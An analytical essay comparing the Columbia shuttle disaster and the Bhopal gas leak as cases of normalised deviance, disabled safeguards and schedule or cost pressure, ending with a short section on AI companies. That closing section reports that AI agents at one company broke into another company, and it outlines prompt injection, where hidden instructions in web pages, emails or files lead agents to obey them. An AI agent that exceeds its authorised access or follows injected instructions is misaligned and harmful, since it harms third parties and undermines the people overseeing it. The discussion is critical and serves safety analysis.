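The end of the Cold War removed NASA's best argument for a large budget, but the agency kept its plans, including an expensive space station. From 1994, the White House budget office made NASA pay for the station's cost overruns out of its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

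| Shuttle programme | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total workforce | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Spending, before inflation | $4.05 billion | $3.27 billion | −19% |

The Board estimated that the shuttle program lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade. That looks slightly high for these years, since the inflation figures in the Board's table of NASA's total budget imply a cut of about a third. NASA also flew the shuttle less often, with seven flights in the 1993 fiscal year and four in 2002. The Board conceded that there was no simple answer to whether the budgets had threatened safety, and a 1994 analysis had called the early cuts a "healthy tightening up".

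The evidence on staffing is stronger. After two close calls on a single flight in July 1999, a review team led by Harry McDonald, the director of a NASA research centre, found that some important technical areas were "one-deep", meaning they relied on a single person. It also warned against accepting a risk just because earlier flights had survived it. By early 2000, NASA's own leaders had concluded that the staff cuts had gone too far.

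### The February 2004 deadline

By 2001, the space station was $4 billion over budget. The White House decided that the American part would stop at a reduced version, called "core complete", unless NASA showed that it could keep to a budget and a schedule. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, told Congress in November 2001 that the administration would hold NASA to this test. A week later, the president nominated him to run NASA. The last piece of the reduced version was Node 2, a module to which the European and Japanese laboratories would attach. The shuttle programme calculated that, at four flights a year, it could launch Node 2 by 19 February 2004.

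Managers thought the launch date for Node 2, a part of the space station, was reasonable when they chose it, and assumed they could move it. But station parts had to be launched in a fixed order, so a delay to one flight delayed the flights behind it. In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded the whole shuttle fleet. Managers kept the date, which left ten flights to prepare and launch in less than 16 months. To save time, they reduced some tests, ran more jobs in parallel, scheduled work over the winter holidays and planned a third shift. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

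In December 2002, the shuttle and station managers showed O'Keefe a slide saying that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, one to two months after the target date of 19 February.

Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quoted Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, as saying that every manager denied there had been schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. Both groups may have been sincere. A manager who asks each week how many spare days are left may consider this ordinary planning, but the people who have to find the days will probably hear a demand. Workers told the Board that colleagues earned praise for every day they found, and that nobody wanted to be the one to say the date was impossible.

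### How foam became a maintenance problem

The shuttle's external tank was coated with foam, usually an inch or two thick. Without this insulation, the cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen inside would have caused ice to form on the outside of the tank and break off at launch. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris. They required the heat shield of the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, to withstand only very slight impacts, of up to 0.006 foot-pounds.

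The first shuttle flight, made by Columbia in April 1981, did not meet these rules, and more than 300 heat-shield tiles had to be replaced afterward. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing Columbia for launch if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. But it landed safely, and so did the flights after it, with an average of 143 dents in the tiles. The Board used Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, for what followed.

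Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge shaped by hand, near the struts that joined the orbiter's nose to the tank. Foam broke off there on at least seven of 113 flights, including Columbia's last. Cameras had a good enough view of the ramp on only 72 of the 113, so the true rate was probably about one in ten.

In December 1988, material from the nose of a booster hit Atlantis and knocked off a tile. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, thought the orbiter looked as if it had been blasted with a shotgun. By luck, the missing tile had covered a thick aluminium plate over an antenna. Gibson later told the Board that the heat of re-entry might otherwise have burned through. NASA changed the booster material and considered the problem closed, although its investigators had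 also recommended looking for ways to eliminate debris and limit the damage it could do.

In 1990, NASA began to describe foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992, after a piece of ramp foam caused the largest area of tile damage on record, one NASA office called the foam loss an "accepted risk" while another said that it was not a safety issue. Only the first label implies that there is a risk, and people who accept a risk should want to know if it has grown. Managers came to treat the two labels as interchangeable, so foam could remain listed as a hazard without anyone treating it as one.

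### The October 2002 strike

On 7 October 2002, Atlantis lost a piece of ramp foam about a foot long, which gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. Under NASA's rules, someone would then have had to solve the problem, or show that it was not a threat, before the next launch. Officials at a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, decided against the classification. They instead gave the tank's managers an "action", which did not block flights, to find the cause by 5 December. The next launch was due on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

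On 31 October, the tank's project manager, Jerry Smelser, told the review for the next flight that it was safe to launch. He argued that no foam loss had caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, the ramp's design hadn't changed, experienced workers had applied the foam, and the chance of losing some was no higher than before. In fact the design had changed, and the chance of losing foam was no higher only because nobody had fixed anything.

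The safety office at headquarters presented an estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". The calculation covered only the 61 flights since the previous loss that NASA knew about, and it treated the two ramps as equally likely to shed foam, though nobody had ever seen the right one shed any. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each is one in 122, which is probably where the 99% came from. At the true rate of about one flight in ten, the chance of losing ramp foam at least once in the next two flights was about 19%.

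The managers at the review settled on "accepted risk" and approved the flight. A delay beyond early December would have kept the space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and caused NASA to miss the Node 2 date.

### A damage model outside its range

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 on a research mission that did not go to the space station. A piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp 81.7 seconds later. Air slowed the light foam almost at once, and the left wing hit it at about 500 miles an hour. Photo analysts spotted the strike the next day, but no camera had captured a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing.

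Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. Boeing's analysts worked through a holiday weekend and estimated the size and speed of the foam with remarkable accuracy. To estimate the damage, they used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep a hole debris will make in a tile:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × *τ*^(1/6))

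Here *p* is the depth of the hole, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, and *ρ* is its density. *V* is its speed at right angles to the tile, *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *τ* are the strength and density of the tile. Doubling both the length and diameter of the debris doubles the predicted depth. Engineers had checked the formula against tests with debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, about 400 times larger. The analyst who did the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here.

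Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the wing's aluminium to the heat of re-entry. The team doubted this for two reasons. In earlier tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris actually made, and the formula left out a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but the earlier tests had used only small debris. The team was now using Crater outside that tested range, so the test results were a poor reason to discount its prediction.

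The leading edge of the wing had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard heat-resistant material, instead of tiles. For these, the team used a similar formula based on 1984 tests with small pieces of ice. According to that formula, debris would break through if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Only one of the foam paths the team calculated ended at the leading edge, at an angle of 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the panels further.

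Little of this doubt reached the managers in charge of the flight. On 24 January, they heard that Columbia might need tile repairs after landing but that there was no safety-of-flight issue. They had gone back to treating foam as a maintenance issue while the damaged shuttle was still in orbit.

### Three requests for images

The US military had equipment that could have photographed Columbia in orbit, and three people asked to use it. On 17 January, the day after launch, Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager. On 21 January, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, who ran the shuttle's integration office. The same day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, emailed his engineering management to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

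Hale contacted the Defense Department about the images on 22 January, and people there started to look into getting them. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images. Nobody she asked knew of one, and she had the request cancelled. She had not asked the Debris Assessment Team. The team's request did not count as a requirement because its members had gone through their engineering managers instead of the mission's chain of command, which is another case of structural secrecy.

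Ham also had little reason to want the pictures. At a meeting on 21 January, she had said that there was not much anyone could do about the damage during the flight. She asked mostly about the argument for flying that managers had accepted in October, because she was helping to run the next launch and might need it again. She looked it up and emailed Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review without challenging the argument.

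The engineers then learned that they would have to show a mandatory need for images, but they couldn't show that the damage was serious enough without the images. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision not to ask for help wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it.

The Board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to find the damage, one of which would have taken almost no effort to use. Astronaut David Brown had filmed the tank as it separated and sent down 35 seconds of video, in which the ramp had already turned out of view. He probably had more footage, but nobody asked him for it.

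Ham's belief that nothing could be done was also doubtful. At the Board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have saved the crew. If managers had known about the hole early enough, Atlantis might have been ready for a rescue launch by about 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until about 15 February. A rescue would have been dangerous, partly because Atlantis's tank had the same kind of foam, but it would have given the crew a chance of survival.

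Even after the accident, many people at NASA doubted that foam could have caused it. Dittemore told reporters that week that foam did not make sense to him as the root cause. On 7 July 2003, at a laboratory in San Antonio, Texas, investigators ran a test that NASA could have run at any point in the previous twenty years. They fired a 1.67-pound block of foam from a gas gun, at about 530 miles an hour, into a leading-edge panel that had flown on Atlantis. The block punched a hole about 16 inches across. It carried more than two million times the energy that the heat shield was designed to withstand, though in a glancing blow only part of that energy goes into the panel.

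### Why the safety staff stayed quiet

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters but did not give it direct authority over safety work across the agency. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work on the shuttle, so the managers whose decisions they were supposed to question also decided how much safety work to pay for. The safety staff had little capacity to run their own analyses, so in meetings they usually had to accept the engineering they were shown or argue against people who knew more about it.

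Cuts in the 1990s further weakened NASA's safety organisation. In 1995, an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended a smaller safety organisation. A contract signed the following year moved many inspections from NASA to United Space Alliance. The company had to pass safety "gates" before it could earn performance fees, but the contract also rewarded on-time launches and let it keep 35% of any savings. In 2000, McDonald's review team urged NASA to make its safety organisation an independent overseer again rather than just a "safety auditor".

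Safety representatives attended the important meetings during Columbia's flight, but did not press for images or question the damage analysis in any depth. One safety contractor asked about the analysis, was told it was adequate, and did not pursue it. A safety official at headquarters raised the subject of images with Bryan O'Connor, the head of the safety office, who deferred to the shuttle managers. The Diaz Team, a NASA group that sought agency-wide lessons, quoted the Board's verdict that the safety programme had been "largely silent and ineffective".

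In 1996, O'Connor resigned as head of the shuttle programme at NASA headquarters because the agency was returning control of it to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which he considered unsafe. He also questioned the argument about foam at the October 2002 review. Timidity is therefore a poor explanation for why he deferred to the programme, and the way his safety job was set up was probably a large part of the reason.

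### How closely Columbia repeated Challenger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com news report, quotes the Board's list of organisational causes, which starts with the compromises NASA made to get the shuttle approved and includes years of tight resources and schedule pressure. The Board also cited "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices", barriers to communication, and an informal chain of command. In its view, NASA had never fixed the organisational failures behind Challenger.

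Some of the parallels rest on much better evidence than others:

| Parallel | Challenger | Columbia | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA flew with damage its design rules did not allow | O-ring erosion | Foam strikes | Documented |
| Managers cited past flights as evidence of safety | 24 safe flights | 112 flights without dangerous foam damage | Documented |
| Safety staff did not challenge the decision | Nobody invited them to the teleconference | They attended but deferred | Documented |
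| Engineers had to prove danger | Recommendation not to launch | Requests for images | Documented for Challenger, partly interpretation for Columbia |
| The schedule changed the decision | Pressure to fly more often | Node 2 deadline | Interpretation |

The case for a reversed burden of proof is weaker for Columbia than for Challenger. Thiokol's engineers openly opposed the launch, while Columbia's engineers asked only for information. Their own analysis, with most of the uncertainties left out, indicated that the shuttle would probably be fine. Ham turned down their request without knowing that it came from the team doing that analysis. In one respect, though, the Columbia decision reflects worse on NASA, because taking pictures would have cost far less than delaying a launch.

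The Board wrote only that the Node 2 deadline "may have begun to influence" decisions, including the one about the October foam strike. Its best evidence is that NASA had classified every earlier loss of ramp foam it knew about as an anomaly, and stopped when the schedule had no time left. But NASA knew of only three earlier losses. The Board also called it unprecedented to plan two more flights before the tank's managers reported back. Yet after heavy foam damage in 1997, NASA flew nine missions with the anomaly still open, though it was trying out fixes on those flights. NASA was also calling foam a turnaround issue more than ten years before Node 2 had a launch date.

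The deadline therefore can't explain why managers believed that foam was harmless. The most likely reading seems to be that it explains why they did not check that belief in October 2002, when checking might have meant a delay, but no document or testimony shows a manager choosing the schedule over safety.

Vaughan's role is also a reason not to count the Board's comparison as independent support for her theory. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. Sally Ride sat on both investigations. Both women knew Challenger extremely well, which helped them recognise what the accidents had in common but may also have made them readier to see similarities. The slides, emails and meeting records are better evidence, because NASA's staff produced them before anyone knew how the flight would end.

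## Disabled safeguards and the blamed worker at Bhopal

Investigators at NASA mostly questioned managers' decisions, but after the Bhopal leak, both Union Carbide and the Indian government blamed a worker who was washing pipes, according to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Union Carbide's lawyers later argued that someone had put water into the tank on purpose. Nobody has settled how the water got in, but there is much less doubt that most of the equipment meant to contain the gas was switched off, disconnected or too small for the job.

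### Why methyl isocyanate had to stay cold

The plant made a pesticide called Sevin using methyl isocyanate (MIC), an intermediate chemical that it produced in one unit and stored until another unit needed it. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes MIC as a volatile, flammable liquid that boils at 39°C (102°F). The vapour injures the eyes and lungs and is heavier than air, so it stays near the ground.

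MIC reacts with water and gives off heat and carbon dioxide. As the liquid warms, MIC also starts to react with itself, which gives off more heat. If the tank can't shed the heat fast enough, each reaction speeds up the other, which engineers call a runaway reaction.

A small amount of water can start such a reaction. *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation in the engineering journal Loss Prevention Bulletin, reports that tank 610, where the leak began, held 41 tonnes of MIC and that between 450 and 900 kilograms of water got in. If each water molecule reacted with one MIC molecule, that would be enough water to react with at most about 7% of the MIC. Much of the heat therefore probably came from MIC reacting with itself, and the product of that reaction made up about half of the residue in the tank. Chloroform, a solvent left over from production, broke down in the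 heat and corroded the steel, and the dissolved iron sped up the reactions. The investigators calculated that the tank must have passed 200°C.

Cooling MIC slows its reaction with water but does not stop it. By the rough rule that reactions double in speed with every 10°C, MIC at 0°C would at first react three or four times more slowly than it did at Bhopal, where the tank was at 15 to 20°C. *UCC's Report*, a campaigners' page, quotes Union Carbide's investigators as writing that the lower temperature would have "considerably extended the time available for corrective action". Union Carbide never let MIC get warmer than 5°C at Bhopal's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia.

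### Six safeguards

Union Carbide had specified several layers of protection for Bhopal. Leveson's book, the *Bulletin*'s summary and MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety Introduction*, a set of slides from Leveson's course, describe what had become of them:

| Safeguard | Purpose | State on the night | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C | Off since June 1984 | To save money, by most accounts |
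| Temperature alarm | Sound at 11°C | Reset to 20°C, or disconnected | The uncooled tank was always above 11°C |
| Vent gas scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby | MIC production had stopped in October |
| Flare tower | Burn gas that got past the scrubber | Out of service | Workers had not replaced a corroded pipe |
| Water curtain | Knock down any remaining gas | Reached 40 to 50 feet, while the gas came out at 108 feet | Its design suited leaks near the ground |
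| Slip blind | Block a pipe in case its valve leaked | Not inserted | The maintenance sheet did not mention it |

A slip blind is a metal disc that workers put in a pipe before washing it. It is the cheapest item on the list.

Leveson writes that managers raised the alarm's threshold, while the *Bulletin* reports that someone disconnected the alarm. Either way, it could not give an early warning. Local managers gave another reason for turning off the refrigeration, saying the unit was too small and had never worked properly. If that is true, it was a reason to buy a bigger one, since the operating manual required refrigeration whenever there was MIC in the system.

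The scrubber and flare tower were too small for a leak this large, even in perfect condition. The scrubber could neutralise about 8 tons of MIC an hour, or 16 tons over a two-hour leak, while estimates of the release range from about 25 tons to more than 40. The gas also reached the scrubber at nearly two and a half times the pressure the equipment could handle. The designers had apparently planned for minor leaks, assuming that refrigeration and careful handling would prevent a major one.

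The last resort was to move MIC into another tank. The operating manual required that tanks be no more than half full or that a spare be available. Tank 610 was 70% full by Union Carbide's figures and more than 80% full according to *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014). The spare tank was nearly empty, but its gauge read 20% full.

### The night of 2–3 December

At 10:20 p.m., the pressure in Tank 610 was about 2 psi above atmospheric, which was normal. The shift changed at 10:45, and at 11:00 the gauge showed 10 psi. The pressure had risen fivefold in forty minutes, but it was still within the normal range, which went up to 25 psi. It is not known whether the new operator had seen the earlier reading. The *Bulletin* considers him justified in thinking the pressure was normal.

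Operators distrusted their gauges. According to the MIT slides, they had instructions to treat stinging eyes as the first sign of a leak. At about 11:30 their eyes began to sting, and they found liquid dripping from a pipe. Leaks were common at the plant, so the supervisor put off investigating until after the tea break.

Sometime between 12:15 and 12:45 a.m., the pressure went off the scale. Workers heard rumbling from the tank and a screech from its safety valve as gas poured out. The crew switched on the scrubber's pumps, but the flow meter showed no flow, and they could not tell whether the pumps or the meter had failed. The operator refused to check the pump unless the supervisor came with him, and the supervisor declined. Because the spare tank's gauge gave a false reading, nobody opened the valve to that tank.

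The toxic gas siren sounded at about 1 a.m. Following company policy, staff turned it off after five minutes, and it stayed off until 2:30. It would have been a poor warning anyway, because it also sounded 20 to 30 times a week for drills and other purposes. When the police called, plant spokesmen first denied that there had been an accident and then said that MIC was not dangerous. Staying indoors with a wet cloth over the face would have given effective protection, according to the United Nations University, but residents did not know this. The police told them to run, and many ran through the gas.

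Estimates of the death toll vary about eightfold. Leveson gives 2,000 as a conservative figure. The Los Angeles Times article *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* reported 2,500 in March 1985. The National Research Council puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. Surf Wiki, which copies Wikipedia, gives an official immediate toll of 2,259, an unofficial estimate of 8,000 deaths within two weeks, and claims of more than 16,000 deaths in all. It also cites a 2006 government affidavit listing 558,125 injuries, 3,900 of them severe and permanently disabling.

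Later deaths explain only part of this range, because the estimate of 8,000 covers only the first two weeks. Macleod, a chemical engineer, thinks the 1989 compensation settlement underestimated the number killed. Families had to prove that the gas had caused a death, and the worst-affected people were poor and had little education.

### Losses, cuts and an ignored audit

Demand for MIC fell sharply after 1981, and by 1984 the plant was running at less than half capacity. Leveson writes that Union Carbide pressed its Indian subsidiary to reduce losses but did not say how. The subsidiary halved its maintenance and operating crews and stopped arranging cover between shifts, so if a worker's replacement did not turn up, nobody did the job. Top managers said that they were cutting only wasteful spending and that overall safety would not suffer. Macleod describes the last round of savings, the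 1983 Operation Improvement Program, as "savage cuts in staffing, maintenance and training".

When the plant opened, operators had the equivalent of two years of college chemistry or chemical engineering, plus six months of company training. As the plant lost money, skilled workers left for more secure jobs, and the company replaced them with less qualified people or not at all. Union Carbide had regularly sent teams of American engineers to inspect the plant, but by 1982 it had stopped directly supervising safety there. In 1983, the chemical engineer who managed the MIC unit resigned because he disapproved of the falling standards, and an electrical engineer replaced him.

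The disaster followed several years of warnings. The MIT slides list six serious incidents between 1981 and 1984, several of them involving MIC. One worker was killed in 1981. In 1982, a Union Carbide safety team found leaking valves, faulty pressure gauges, a dead alarm at the flare tower and workers cleaning filters without slip blinds. It also recommended a more powerful water curtain. The plant's manager said he had dealt with everything in the team's report, but several of the same faults were present two years later. Macleod writes that the company fired union leaders who raised safety concerns, and that a local journalist, Raj Keswani, repeatedly wrote about the dangers and was ignored.

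Union Carbide also had a more specific warning, though it concerned the company's West Virginia plant. In September 1984, company inspectors there described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in an MIC tank, according to *Rethinking Bhopal*, a process safety analysis. They rated the MIC hazards a "major concern" that did not require "imminent" correction, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Knowing that the Bhopal disaster happened three months later probably makes the warning stand out more than it did at the time, because this was one survey among many.

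Cost-cutting explains the loss of some safeguards better than others. The evidence is strongest for staffing. The company had eliminated the job of the supervisor who should have overseen the pipe washing, and the person responsible for inserting the slip blind had not come to work. Cost was also the usual explanation for turning off the refrigeration. But the 1982 audit had already found people washing filters without slip blinds, a year before the deepest cuts. The water curtain was too low because of its design, although a company with more money might have replaced it when its own auditors pointed out the problem.

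### How water became part of the routine

People at the plant were using water near a chemical that reacts violently with it. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace this to a series of decisions that each solved a real problem.

Union Carbide's standard required stainless steel for all equipment that handled MIC, because rust makes MIC form a solid that clogs pipes and stops valves from closing fully. The builders at Bhopal saved money by using carbon steel for the pipes that vented gas from the storage tanks. This was defensible at the time because a constant flow of nitrogen through the tanks was supposed to keep moist air out of those pipes, so they should not have rusted.

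Then the pumps that moved MIC to the pesticide unit proved unreliable. The operators found they could instead push the MIC out by closing a tank's vent valve and letting nitrogen build up to 14 psi. But with the valve closed, nitrogen no longer flowed through the vent pipes, so air got in, the pipes rusted, and the solid began to clog them. Workers washed the pipes with water to clear them.

The new method of moving MIC, a workaround for the pumps, also depended on valves that could hold pressure. It failed because it caused clogging deposits that stopped the valves from closing tightly. *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), an Indian government study, described both the clogging and the washing as routine. Bloch and Vaughen quote its finding that the clogging "seems to have been well accepted by the plant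 operating staff".

This is close to what Vaughan found in the shuttle programme, and it fits the term "normalization of deviance" better than the budget cuts do. But NASA's engineers measured each new kind of O-ring damage and wrote down why they accepted it. Bloch and Vaughen describe no comparable review of the changes' combined effects at Bhopal.

### The case for the pipe washing

The official Indian explanation is that the water came from washing out pipes. A relatively new worker was clearing some clogged pipes and filters with water. He correctly closed the valves between those pipes and the MIC tanks, but nobody inserted the slip blind. He reportedly knew that the valves leaked, yet he did not check whether the pipes were properly isolated because, he said, that was not his job. The maintenance department was responsible for it.

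On this theory, water got past the valves, rose about 7 metres and travelled some 150 metres through shared vent pipes to Tank 610. The best evidence is that operators tried and failed to pressurise the tank with nitrogen on 30 November and 1 December. Nitrogen was therefore escaping somewhere, and the *Bulletin* argues that water probably entered by the same route.

Macleod lists three objections: the water did not have enough pressure to reach the tank, closed valves were in the way, and investigators found no water when they drilled into the vent pipe at its lowest point two months later. She also gives the replies. Nobody knows exactly which valves were open during the washing. The runaway reaction could have blown the pipe clear, or the water could have drained through leaking joints, several of which had been reported.

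Both sides argue partly from missing evidence. The dry pipe is some evidence against the washing theory, but it would be stronger if someone had drilled into the pipe the day after the leak.

### The case for sabotage

In March 1985, the head of Union Carbide's investigation, Ron Van Mynen, said that 120 to 240 gallons of water could have entered the tank "inadvertently or deliberately". His team had considered both the washing and a direct connection between a water hose and the tank's nitrogen line. A company vice president, Jackson Browning, thought it unlikely that anyone had confused the water and nitrogen connections, because they had different colours, labels and sizes. But Warren Anderson, the chairman, declined to accuse anyone. "I can't impute malice here at all," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*.

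By December, Union Carbide had suggested sabotage in a filing to an Indian commission of inquiry. The government's scientists rejected the idea, and a press release about their study called it "obviously an afterthought", according to a news report that Sikh Heritage Education republished. The description is a little unfair, since the company had raised the possibility of a deliberate act in March, though it did not accuse a worker of malice at that time.

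*Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (Kalelkar, 1988) gives the fullest version of the sabotage claim. Ashok Kalelkar worked for Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that Union Carbide had commissioned. In his account, a disgruntled employee who wanted to spoil a batch of MIC removed a pressure gauge from Tank 610 and attached a water hose. Macleod summarises the evidence as a missing gauge, a hose left running, altered log sheets, unhappy employees and a commotion during the tea break. She calls it circumstantial and reports that everyone on shift that night disputes it.

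Critics also question Kalelkar's independence. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* points out that he was presented as an independent consultant but had served on Union Carbide's investigation team. This is a fair reason for caution, though India's government was no more neutral, because it was building a legal case against the company. Union Carbide also had some excuse for producing its evidence late. According to BTW Media, the company's 1985 investigators said the Indian authorities had kept them from interviewing most employees directly.

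A bigger weakness is that the physical evidence, a missing gauge and a running hose, suggests that someone put water straight into the tank but does not show that he meant harm. Macleod discusses the possibility that a worker connected water by mistake while trying to pressurise the tank with nitrogen. Browning's point about colours and sizes counts against this, but she notes that an estimated 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars despite similar precautions. Bloch and Vaughen suggest that someone may have flushed the tank's clogged vent valve with water to get production going again. A worker who had done either might well have altered the logs afterwards.

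Sabotage therefore needs more evidence than the other explanations, and Kalelkar's evidence does not seem strong enough. The washing theory is also unproven. Macleod, who told campaigners in Bhopal that she did not support their case against Dow, Union Carbide's later owner, concludes that it is now too late to be sure, because nobody preserved the evidence and interviewed witnesses properly at the start.

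### Does it matter how the water got in?

Leveson discusses the dispute only in a footnote. She accepts that it matters for legal liability but argues that it makes no difference to understanding why the accident happened. In her view, the worker who washed the pipes was a minor and "somewhat irrelevant player", and if his mistake had not set off an accident, something else would have.

The first part of this argument holds up well. Of the six safeguards in the table, only the slip blind's usefulness depends on how the water got in. It would have helped if the water came from the washing, but not if it came from a hose attached to the tank. The other five were meant to detect a reaction, slow it or deal with the gas, whatever the cause. In either case, a colder tank would have given the crew more time, and a smaller stock of MIC would have produced less gas.

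Union Carbide argued in 1985 that no safety system can protect against deliberate malicious acts. This would be a good defence if the saboteur had also disabled the safeguards, but in Kalelkar's account he did not. The refrigeration had already been off for nearly six months and the scrubber on standby for nearly six weeks. Even if that account is entirely correct, a man who wanted to ruin a batch of chemicals killed thousands of people because managers had already switched off safeguards and stored so much MIC next to a city.

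Working safeguards may not have prevented the disaster. Macleod thinks they could have prevented it or made it much less severe, but Leveson's figures show that the scrubber and flare were too small for a leak of this size. The amount of MIC stored may therefore have mattered more than any broken device. The plant held 183,000 pounds (83 tonnes) of MIC when it stopped making more in October, according to *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*. After the accident, it turned all the remaining MIC into pesticide by 22 December, less than three weeks later. The MIC in Tank 610 would have been harder to use up because the tank would not hold pressure, but the speed of this conversion suggests that the plant did not need to keep so much for so long.

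Leveson's claim that something else would have triggered an accident is the weakest part of her argument. She cites a similar leak the year before as support. But neither that leak nor the plant's other incidents killed thousands of people, so they show that triggers were common, not that a catastrophe was certain. The plant was also closing down, by Macleod's account, and might have run out of MIC first. The sister plant in Institute may be a better comparison. After Bhopal, Union Carbide said the same kind of accident could not happen there because of its better equipment and staff. Eight months later, a leak of a different, less toxic chemical put about 100 people in hospital. This leak was far less serious than Bhopal, but it shows that better resources did not remove the danger.

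The cause of the leak also matters more for prevention than Leveson allows. Managers who fear another washing accident should check slip blinds and fix valves, while those who fear sabotage should control who can reach the tanks and perhaps ask why their workers are so angry. The plant would need refrigeration and smaller stocks in either case, so it is a mistake for investigators to stop once they have found the person who let the water in.

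### Managers, operators and the 2010 convictions

One objection to Leveson's argument is that it could excuse everyone. If the worker's mistake resulted from his working conditions, so did the managers' decisions from theirs. Their parent company wanted smaller losses, and the plant had few customers.

But the managers had more control than the man washing the pipes. He had one task on one shift and no say over the refrigeration, the stock or the staffing. The managers had almost six months to turn the refrigeration back on, and the manual required them to. The engineer who resigned in 1983 had worked under similar pressure and still saw that standards were falling. Leveson writes that safety declined "without any particular single decision to do so". This describes the overall decline, but particular people decided on some of the steps, such as turning off the refrigeration and changing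 the alarm so that it would not sound.

Her argument does not excuse every front-line worker either. The supervisor left a leak until after the tea break, and later would not go with the operator to check a pump. Both were poor choices, even by the standards of a badly run plant. The first is easier to understand, because leaks were common and usually harmless. When he made the second, gas was already escaping, and he may simply have been frightened.

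In 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, an Indian court convicted eight former executives of Union Carbide India, the subsidiary that ran the plant, of causing death by negligence. One had already died. The other seven received two years in prison, the longest sentence the law allowed, and fines of 100,000 rupees, or about $2,100. The court released them on bail at once and allowed them to appeal. BTW Media lists the final outcome of those appeals as unknown.

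The court placed responsibility at the blunt end, as Leveson's analysis does, although she was explaining the accident rather than assigning guilt. The judgment did not extend to the American parent company, Union Carbide. How much blame the company deserves depends partly on whether its managers in the United States approved turning off the refrigeration, whether it fully shared its 1982 audit with the Indian subsidiary, and who was supposed to make sure that someone acted on the audit. These points are still in dispute.

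## Evidence of the same patterns in AI companies

After the shuttle accidents, investigators could read NASA's memos and question the people who wrote them. No outsider has had that much access to a frontier developer. Most public evidence about AI companies comes from their own reports, former employees, journalists and a few short visits by outside researchers. A subpoena may bring out more. Alabama's attorney general issued it to OpenAI in August 2026 over an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into another company.

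### Accepted risks

In a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies had come to treat the risk of prompt injection as normal. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent that reads it follows them. Developers have no reliable way to prevent this. Willison (2025) quotes Rehberger as writing that companies treat the outputs of AI models "as if they were reliable, predictable, and safe", although the models do not follow instructions consistently. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies lower their guard or stop having a person check what an agent does, because "it worked last time."

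Vaughan's idea requires a standard that people depart from. At NASA, the standard was that O-rings should come back undamaged. For AI agents, it has to come from ordinary software security, where programmers treat outside input as hostile until they have checked it. Shostack (2026), in *Secure By Design roundup*, supports Rehberger on this point, writing that people are coming to accept AI defences that would be shocking in any other context. It is harder to show that the companies once held their agents to this standard and then slipped. If a company accepted the risk from the start, that may have been a bad decision, but it is not an example of the drift Vaughan describes.

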